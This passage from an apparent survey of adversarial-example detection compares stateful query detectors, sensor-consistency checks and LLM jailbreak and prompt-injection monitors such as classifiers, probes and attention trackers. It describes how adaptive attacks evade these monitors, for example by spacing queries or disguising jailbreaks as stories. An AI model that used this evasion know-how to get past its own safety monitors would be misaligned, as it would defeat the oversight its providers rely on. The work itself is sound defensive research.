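| Mixed | × 1.7 | × 47.3 |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | × 1.2 | × 3.2 |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | × 1.02 | × 2.1 |

The forward version finds important neurons in one layer while the accelerator computes the next. The paper's claim of only 2% overhead comes from this version on AlexNet, but it was also the least accurate version. Following the path through only the last three layers may be a better compromise. This was almost as accurate on AlexNet as following all eight, and took about 1.1 times the model's normal running time.

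Unlike the designers of many detectors, Gan, Qiu and colleagues tested theirs, Ptolemy, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. Ptolemy's path depends on rankings and thresholds, which have no useful gradient, so they gave the attack the smoother goal of matching the altered image's activations to those of a genuine image from another class. The attack tried five such images and kept the best result. Every attack fooled the model. Ptolemy still detected these examples, though less accurately as the attack matched more layers. Examples that matched only three layers were easier to detect than ordinary adversarial examples.

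This test is more demanding than the one for AdvScan, but it makes the attacker's task harder than necessary. To evade Ptolemy, an image needs enough of its important neurons to lie inside the class path. Usually fewer than 5% of neurons are important. The attack tried to match every activation, including those the detector ignores, to those of one particular image, although the class path combines about 100 images. Gan, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that matching every activation is sufficient but not necessary. Their limited search for images with the right path produced unrecognisable pictures, and they left better search methods to future work.

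The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the amount of change is more informative than the success rate. The mean squared change was 0.007 on average and 0.035 at most. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the average corresponds to a typical change of about 21 steps out of 255, which is large for an adversarial example. Ptolemy could be forcing attackers to alter images noticeably. The change could also be large because the attack had to match thousands of activations that have no effect on the detector. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an attack aimed at the path itself.

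## Query history, second sensors and scene context

The detectors described so far use signals that depend on the submitted input, whether measured at a layer of the network or by a probe above the chip. A vehicle's speed sensor and a record of earlier queries provide information that can't be derived from that input. Tramèr's theorem is a reason to doubt detectors that use only the altered input, but not necessarily those that also use such information.

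Detectors that use query history try to stop an attacker from finding adversarial examples by querying the model, though the examples still exist. They work this way because a query record, unlike a speed reading, can't contradict a false label.

### Why attackers without the weights send similar queries

An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate how each pixel affects the output by comparing queries. If $F$ is the model's score for a class and $v$ is the value of one pixel, the estimate is

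$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\approx\frac{F(v+h)-F(v)}{h}.$$

A finite-difference estimate of the gradient is accurate only if the step size $h$ is small, so the two queries must be nearly identical. An image has thousands of pixels, so even efficient methods need many such pairs.

If the model returns only labels, the attacker needs even more queries. In that case NES, a widely used attack named after natural evolution strategies, estimates a score by submitting slightly different copies of an image and counting how often each label comes back. With its default settings, one step of the search uses 4 nearby points and 50 copies of each, or 200 queries. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking that the label stays wrong.

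Both methods produce long runs of near-duplicate queries. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries from three attacks on an ImageNet model were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images.

### A similarity detector for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first detector to use this pattern against adversarial examples. They designed it for a company that hosts a model and requires customers to open an account. The detector passes each query through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the encoder to give similar lists for an image and its rotated, cropped or brightened copies, and different lists for different images.

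For a new query $x$, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries $x_i$ from the same account and computes the average distance between their encodings:

$$s(x)=\frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\|e(x)-e(x_i)\|_2.$$

If the average falls below a threshold, the company cancels the account and clears its record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that if a customer submitted CIFAR-10's training images in random order, 0.1% of them would trigger an alarm. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later re-tested the detector and give the threshold as 1.44 in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

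Real customers may send less varied images than that. Someone who submits successive frames of a video also sends near-duplicates, so the false positive rate could be much higher for some services.

The table shows how many alarms various attacks triggered, on average, before they produced one adversarial CIFAR-10 image. The model returned only labels.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
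|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with learned disguises | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack through a substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector can't raise an alarm before an account's 51st query, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The unmodified attacks triggered an alarm about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible. They always succeeded, but an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

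The last three rows are adaptive attacks. In two of them, the attacker disguises each query and hopes the answer will still be informative. Changing the brightness didn't evade the detector at all. That attack also triggered an alarm every 51 queries, and it triggered fewer alarms in total only because Chen and colleagues had made NES use fewer queries. A network trained to disguise queries did better, with one alarm per 138 queries.

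Chen and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to avoid every alarm while using a single account, by flushing old queries out of the record. If the company keeps each account's last 10,000 queries, one adversarial image would cost about \$1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with about \$20 without the detector.

### Blacklight's shared fingerprints

When the company cancels an attacker's account, an attacker with many accounts can continue the same attack from another. Li and colleagues consider such attackers common, and tested one against Chen and colleagues' detector. The attacks succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time, and the detector flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. The share is low because of the detector's design, since at most one query in 51 can trigger an alarm if each alarm clears the record of past queries.

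Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help. It refuses suspicious queries and leaves the accounts open. Such a large record needs a fast method of comparison. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a server. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255.
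2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every run of 20 consecutive numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret value and apply a one-way hash, a function that turns it into an effectively random number and is impractical to reverse.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel value by one step out of 255. About one value in 50 then crosses a rounding boundary, so a run of 20 values stays the same with a probability of $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Roughly 33 of the 50 hashes still match, and Blacklight flags the image. Unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes. The attacker can't predict which runs will be in the fingerprint, because that depends on the secret value, which changes whenever the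 company clears the record.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with five static attacks. It detected all of them before they succeeded, usually within 2 to 7 queries, though the boundary attack took 19 to 48 on average. Fewer than 0.1% of benign images triggered an alarm. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and waited for the company's daily reset of its query record would have needed about three years to attack one CIFAR-10 image.

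Blacklight also did well in Li and colleagues' own adaptive tests. Some attacks that added noise to their queries, or shifted and rotated them, still found an adversarial example, but Blacklight detected all of these. The researchers also tested a hypothetical attacker who could learn the exact gradient from each answer. This attacker would need only about six queries with C&W and three with PGD, but Blacklight would still detect 100% of the C&W attacks and 81% of the PGD attacks.

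### What the refusals reveal

An attacker whose query is refused learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues had considered this kind of leak in their own detector, where the attacker loses an account with every alarm. They calculated that the attacker would learn at most about 5.6 bits about the encoder from each account. With Blacklight, an attacker who is refused loses only that query. The change that made extra accounts useless therefore also made the detector easier to study.

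Feng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks around this leak. Earlier adaptive attacks had disguised their queries without regard to the response, but the new ones used the responses to find a spacing between queries at which the detector accepted them and the answers were still informative. The attacks required no prior knowledge of which detector the company used or how it was configured.

Against Blacklight, the success rate of NES rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 100% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack averaged about 1,540 queries, compared with 900 on an undefended model that also returned scores. Some attacks remained much less effective, and the boundary attack reached only 38% on ImageNet. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and for every combination of dataset and query-refusing detector that Feng and colleagues tested, at least one attack succeeded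 at least 99% of the time. At typical prices, the extra queries cost from under \$1 to about \$18 per image.

Stricter settings didn't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues in effect lowered the number of matching hashes Blacklight needed to treat queries as similar from 25 to 15. On about a million images, this raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with 10 million benign queries a day would wrongly refuse 90,000 of them instead of 20,000. Every attack in the test still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacks adapted by spacing their queries further apart.

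Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed the trade-off between detecting attacks and flagging legitimate queries by mistake. They derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. A company can't avoid the trade-off just by choosing a better threshold.

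A company could also hide its refusals by returning a random label to a suspicious query, which would make the detector harder to study. Feng and colleagues object that an attacker may be able to recognise random answers from their distribution. Random labels could also give the attacker a wrong answer without an adversarial image, since submitting an unaltered image twice would be enough to get one.

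The account-based detector did no better in the re-test. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts, depending on the attack, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed at least 82. Most of the attacks did this without having to evade the detector. The one that used 21 accounts made 1,063 queries, so it still triggered an alarm about every 51 queries, but it needed fewer queries than the attacks of 2019. Any defence that relies on attackers needing many queries becomes weaker as attacks become more efficient.

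Later designs look for more than pairs of similar images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a query with individual earlier ones causes false alarms, because benign queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar, and that attackers can evade the comparison by tuning the spacing between queries. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also records the model's answers. Successive answers tend to be correlated during an attack, and may remain so after the attacker has spaced the images further apart. The detector has two phases and combines this correlation with image similarity. Its designers tested it on adaptive attacks, but the results for Blacklight are a reason to wait for independent tests.

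### Attacks that arrive finished

An attacker who finds an adversarial example in private, using the target's weights or a substitute model, may need only one query, and the query history then contains nothing similar to compare it with. Chen et al. and Li et al. both state that their detectors can't catch examples transferred from a substitute model.

Chen and colleagues recommend combining the detector with a model trained on adversarial examples made for several other networks. In their CIFAR-10 test, this training reduced the success rate of transferred C&W examples from 59.1% to 16.4%, counting any wrong label as a success. It also almost doubled the model's error rate on unaltered images, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

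Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who will accept any misclassified image can submit unrelated photographs until the model makes a mistake. With a model that is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 attempts.

### Comparing parts of one recording

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector for attacks on speech recognition, which add faint noise to a recording so that the model transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. The detector transcribes the first half of the recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should agree for an ordinary recording, but an adversarial perturbation is designed for the whole recording and may fail when the recording is cut in half. Both transcripts come from the same recording, so the check uses no outside information,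 although it can appear to.

The detector measures disagreement with the word error rate, $(S+D+I)/N$, where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference text. One unaltered recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Its first half gave "then good bye said the raps", which has one wrong word in six, an error rate of 17%. An altered recording gave "this is an adversarial example", and its first half gave "thes on adequate". None of these three words matches the beginning of the full transcript, so the error rate is 100%.

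The ROC-AUC against static attacks was 0.94 on Mozilla's Common Voice recordings and 0.93 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook extracts. Yang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, but their results only partly support their conclusion that the method resists them. When the attacker optimised the perturbation for both the whole recording and its first half, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.61, not much better than guessing. When the defender cut the recording at a random point, the ROC-AUC was 0.89 if the attacker had prepared only for a cut in the middle and 0.79 if the attacker had prepared for three cutting points.

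Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the detector. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later paper on audio defences, reports that their attack accounted for various cutting points and fooled the detector every time with very little added noise. This fits the theorem, because both transcripts come from the same recording and the attacker therefore controls both. In the terms used for image detectors, the detector is output-only and, like feature squeezing, runs the model on a changed copy of the input.

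### An object's label and its motion

A self-driving car's software labels each object and tracks it by drawing a box around it in successive video frames. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a detector called PercepGuard that compares the label with the track. Boxes around people are tall and narrow and usually appear towards the sides of the picture, while boxes around cars are wider and tend to move differently.

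PercepGuard describes each box by its height, its width and the two coordinates of its centre. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, takes the series of boxes and predicts what kind of object would produce it. If the prediction differs from the label, the detector raises an alarm. The detector doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker caused the wrong label, for example with a sticker, a screen on the back of a car or a light shining into the camera.

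On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, the false positive rate was at most 5% and the detection rate for static attacks reached 99%. The attacks used conspicuous adversarial patches. If the 5% applies to each tracked object and false alarms are independent, a car tracking 20 objects would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The car's software would need to respond safely to frequent alarms.

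The attacker can also design the patch to change the boxes. A patch that makes a car look like a person can make the software draw a tall, narrow box around the car. Detection fell to 85.6% against these adaptive attacks. The attacker can influence both the label and the boxes because they come from the same video.

Man and colleagues therefore added the speed of the observing car and the object's speed relative to it, which can come from speed sensors and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its distance to an object ahead stays constant, the object must also be moving at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. That is too fast for a pedestrian, whatever the shape of the object's box. These readings raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in a driving simulator.

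This is the clearest evidence so far that a signal outside the attacker's input helps against an adaptive attack. The gain depends on correct speed readings. The paper's threat model allows the attacker to alter any combination of sensors, and an attacker who also falsified the speeds might make the track look consistent again, though falsifying them takes much more than a patch.

Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on real vehicles, displaying patches on a screen or with a projector. It detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

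The method can only detect a false label if the true and false classes move differently. It could hardly distinguish a stop sign from a yield sign, since neither moves. It also needs an object to track, so it doesn't address attacks that make an object disappear. Man and colleagues claim only that it detects wrong labels.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object's identity using estimates of its components. The paper reports that adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on object tracking. This measure is more useful than a detection rate alone because it shows how much harder the attacker's task became. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several forms of reasoning about an object to detect wrong labels, and aims to do so fast enough for a moving vehicle.

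### Fusing sensors and comparing them

Adding lidar doesn't always protect a system from attacks on its camera. Many self-driving systems already combine the two sensors, and their designers often regard this as a protection because a patch that confuses the camera doesn't change the distances that the lidar measures. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) tested models that locate objects in three dimensions and get most of their information about position from lidar. The models failed to detect a vehicle carrying an adversarial patch, even though the attack changed only the camera images.

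Fusing two sensors differs from comparing them. A fusion model merges their data into one answer, so a strong false signal from the camera can outweigh a correct one from the lidar. Suppose a system averages two estimates of the probability that there is a vehicle ahead and brakes if the average exceeds 0.5. The lidar gives 0.80, but an adversarial patch has reduced the camera's estimate to 0.02. The average is 0.41, so the car doesn't brake. A consistency check would raise an alarm because the two estimates differ by 0.78.

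Real fusion models combine learned features in more complicated ways, but they also aren't trained to report when sensors disagree. They are trained to give the right answer on ordinary data, where both sensors are usually reliable. The attack is therefore evidence against treating fusion as a defence, but it doesn't measure how well an explicit comparison of the sensors would work. PercepGuard's test with speed readings comes closer to measuring that, though only in simulation.

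When a camera and lidar disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. They also disagree without any attack, because a camera sees poorly in the dark and lidar may miss glass. Their clocks must match as well. If the distance to an object is shrinking by 15 metres every second, a lidar reading that arrives a tenth of a second late puts the object 1.5 metres from its current position. The defender has to tolerate such errors, so an attacker can hide changes that stay within that tolerance.

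### Two checks and one attacker

Suppose a camera check and a lidar check each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to conclude that only 1% will pass both, since $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. That is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that passing one check makes an attack no more likely to pass the other. If each check misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that passes both is

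$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

| Relation between the two checks | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% |
| Misses with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Both miss exactly the same attacks | 10% |
| One attacker controls both signals and optimises against both checks | up to 100% |

The last row doesn't come from the formula, because the 10% was measured on attacks that weren't designed to pass both checks. An attacker who controls both signals can look for an input that does. If only 5% of attackers can always pass both checks and the misses are independent for the rest, the overall share that passes is $0.05+0.95\times0.01$, or about 6% instead of 1%.

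Feng and colleagues combined Blacklight with a second query-history detector that uses a different kind of fingerprint, and one of their attacks still succeeded 95% of the time. The attack treated the pair as a single system and adjusted its queries until both detectors accepted them. PercepGuard's miss rate rose from 1% to 14.4% when the attacker designed the patch to change the label and the bounding boxes together.

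Separate sensors don't necessarily fail independently. Comparing two cameras can expose an attacker who shines a light into one of them. But if the attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the sticker appears in both images, and if both cameras use the same model, they will probably produce the same mistake. Lidar would not detect a flat sticker, but it wouldn't show which sign it was either. An attacker who can change an object's shape as well as its appearance may be able to mislead the camera and the lidar at once.

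## Internal-signal detectors for language models

Attacks on language models use text instead of altered pixels or traffic signs. A jailbreak is an attempt to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, as *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) defines it, an application gives the model an instruction and some data, and the attacker alters the data so that the model carries out a different instruction. The altered data may be an email or a web page that the user never sees.

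Neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection has to be a small change to an existing input. An adversarial image must stay within a budget $\varepsilon$ of an original whose correct label is known, but a jailbreak can look nothing like the plain request it replaces. Tramèr's theorem concerns changes up to a given distance, so it has little bearing on these attacks. A jailbreak is adversarial because the provider forbids the answer, and an injection is adversarial because it changes the model's task, even if the new task is harmless. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) calls the change of task "task drift" and compares it to breaking the rule, used in some operating systems, that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both.

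### Classifiers that read the text

The simplest detectors take the prompt, the reply or both as input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for prompts and another that checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", which sets out categories of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real queries.

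The reply classifier is an output-only detector, and the prompt classifier uses neither the guarded model's outputs nor its internals. Both are therefore baselines that an internal signal has to beat.

A reply in coded language can look harmless unless the classifier also sees the prompt that set up the code. To catch such replies, Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. They paid red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break it, to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the older system, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If serious jailbreaks turned up at random at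 the older system's rate, there would still be a 21% chance of finding two or fewer, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain.

Evading a text classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss is perhaps the closest equivalent to the larger perturbations that attackers need to evade some image detectors. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

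### Linear probes

In work on language models, a probe is a small classifier trained on hidden activations, not an antenna. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations $\psi_t$ at token $t$ and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top\psi_t+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, $\psi_t$ contains the activations of every layer. The model has already computed these values, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 values each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

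Training is harder than the formula suggests, because the labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to decide while the model is still writing. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the raw score over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight the training loss at each position by

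$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

A position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. A harmful exchange therefore needs high scores at only some positions. The weighting also means that a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

### Activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi and colleagues designed TaskTracker to detect prompt injections. It records the activations at the last token twice, once when the model has seen only the user's request $u$ and again after it has read the external text $d$. The signal is the difference:

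$$\Delta=h(u,d)-h(u).$$

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email. An ordinary email changes the model's activations by adding content to summarise, while an email with a hidden instruction also adds a second task. Subtracting $h(u)$, the activations for the request alone, from $h(u,d)$, the activations after the model has also read the email, removes much of the variation between requests. A linear probe then classifies the difference, $\Delta$. The attacker can't change $h(u)$, so the defender has a reference that detectors for altered images lack, since they don't have the original image. The attacker can still influence $h(u,d)$ through the email.

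Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary injected instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. With a suitable layer, its ROC-AUC was above 0.99 for all six models. In a harder test, the clean texts contained the same questions as the altered ones, but as part of the prose instead of as instructions. A probe on layer 7 of a small model scored 0.58, and one on layer 23 scored 0.997. The later layers apparently reflect whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction, which the wording alone doesn't determine.

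| Detector | Abdelnabi and colleagues' test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields, a proprietary text classifier | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard, an open text classifier | 0.974 | 0.728 |

The private set had about 13,000 examples, including longer documents, other languages and text from software tools. TaskTracker was less accurate on these new kinds of input and fell behind Prompt Shields, which had been trained on similar data. TaskTracker moved ahead again after being retrained on the same data. Its scores were about the same whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so an alarm indicates an attempted attack that may not have succeeded.

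### Attention patterns

Language models process text with attention heads, small components that each spread a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens to determine how much to draw on each. Hung and colleagues noticed that an injection draws some heads' attention away from the original instruction. Their detector, Attention Tracker, adds up the weight $\alpha_i$ that the last token gives to the instruction $I$ and averages the result over a chosen set of heads $H$:

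$$\mathrm{FS}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\;\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

The detector flags an input if its focus score is low. An attention head qualifies for $H$ if its mean weight on normal text, minus four standard deviations, exceeds its mean weight on attacks plus four standard deviations. With means of 0.6 and 0.2, a head qualifies if both standard deviations are 0.04 (0.44 against 0.36) but not if they are 0.06 (0.36 against 0.44). Only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, an open model, qualified.

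Hung and colleagues chose the heads using 30 generated sentences, with and without a very simple injection, and reported that the same heads work on other data. On two public test sets, the detector had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97 for all five models. Prompt Guard scored 0.97 on one set and 0.75 on the other.

The claim did not hold for AI agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the detector on AgentDojo, where the injections are inside data that an agent retrieves with software tools. Detection was close to chance for most model families. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to long, structured tool outputs, which violate the assumption that attention normally stays on the instruction. Hung and colleagues had found that the length of the data made little difference, but they had not tested agents. Kawasaki and Lee used only 51 AgentDojo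 samples, too few for precise figures, but sample size would not easily explain a fall from 0.97 to near chance.

They also built a replacement that uses all the heads and weights each by how well it separates attacks from normal text. It improved detection in several agent tests but still transferred poorly to AgentDojo. Treating the heads as independent worked better than modelling how they vary together, probably because estimating those relationships from limited data led to overfitting. The jailbreak detector based on Mahalanobis distance does model such relationships.

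A physical signal can also reveal an injection's effects, as with ClawGuard, which looks for hijacked agents in a laptop's radio emissions.

### Gradients and refusals

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, use the direction of a gradient to recognise unsafe prompts. They pair the prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how training would change the weights to make that reply more likely. In certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, the gradients for unsafe prompts point in similar directions, while those for safe prompts do not. If $P$ is the set of these rows and columns, the score is the average similarity to a stored reference:

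$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(g_p(x),\,g_p^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Two safe and two unsafe prompts are enough to choose $P$ and compute the reference.

On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts using the open model Llama 2. Its precision of 85.6% implies that it flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Llama Guard, a text classifier made by fine-tuning the same model on about 10,000 examples, caught 82.5% of the unsafe prompts and flagged about 15% of the safe ones. Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a much larger model, whether each prompt was safe. It did better than both, catching 97% of the unsafe prompts and flagging 11% of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe ones, compared with 40% for Llama Guard.

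Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the prompts in XSTest are short sentences. The results are therefore better evidence that the method recognises harmful requests than that it detects them when they are disguised. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack made GradSafe ineffective.

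Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measure how easily a small change would make the model refuse. They sample several replies to a prompt and compute $f$, the share that are not refusals. If most are refusals, the detector rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it shifts the prompt's embeddings $e$, the lists of numbers that represent its words, in $P$ random directions $u_i$ and estimates a gradient:

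$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(e+\mu u_i)-f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i.$$

Suppose the model refuses 3 times out of 10, so $f=0.7$, but refuses 8 times out of 10 after a slight shift, so $f=0.2$. The gradient is then large, and the detector flags the input. Like dropout uncertainty for images, the score is computed only from outputs, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak methods against Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, from 76.7% to 25.7%. With $P$ directions and $N$ replies for each version of a prompt, it needs up to $N(P+1)$ replies per prompt, which would be 110 if $N$ and $P$ were both ten. Generating the replies in parallel saves time, but a linear probe needs no extra replies.

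### Probes and text classifiers on the same data

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. With the probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small text classifier and nearly as well as one about three times that size, made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers.

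Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only a little. The Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the other text classifier's, so the probe was more likely to catch what the Haiku classifier missed.

The exchanges were fixed in advance, so this was a static test of the probe. It may also have favoured the probe, because people in the paper's earlier red-teaming campaigns were trying to evade text classifiers. If the exchanges came from such campaigns, they would include attacks adapted to text classifiers but none adapted to the probe.

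Anthropic's production system combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the classifier, and the final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{text}}$. The table compares this system with three that use only text.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
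| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in refusals is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but their rebuilt version of the older system already refused only 0.073%. Both the exchange classifier and the two text classifiers in sequence also refused fewer queries than the system with the probe. At 0.05%, a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them, including any real attacks.

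The red-teaming doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust. If the system had the same rate of serious jailbreaks as the two text classifiers in sequence, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries. The campaigns also tested different protected models and, in some cases, used different questions and rewards. The comparison on fixed data is better evidence that the combination helps.

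In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That is encouraging, but paid participants had also failed to find one for the two text classifiers in sequence, and experts outside the bounty programme then found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

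### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) describes probes trained on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the prompt, not the reply. They worked reasonably well on short prompts, but some failed almost completely when the harmful request appeared within a very long one.

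Averaging scores across all tokens explains the worst failure, missing harmful requests in long prompts. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is 0.1 in a 500-token prompt, just above a threshold of zero, but almost −1 in a 500,000-token prompt. Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores in each ten-token window using learned weights, then takes the highest average.

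| | Simple average | Learned weights over the whole prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
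| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The selected probe had never trained on long prompts, so its design fixed most of the problem with them. When attacks developed over several turns or took the form of a story, it still missed about twice as many as the prompted model. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but their table lists an overall error of 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.38% for the best probe. That probe had trained on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

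The strongest argument for probes is again their cost, which was less than a ten-thousandth of the prompted model's. Using the probe's confident answers and sending the other 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google has since drawn on these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

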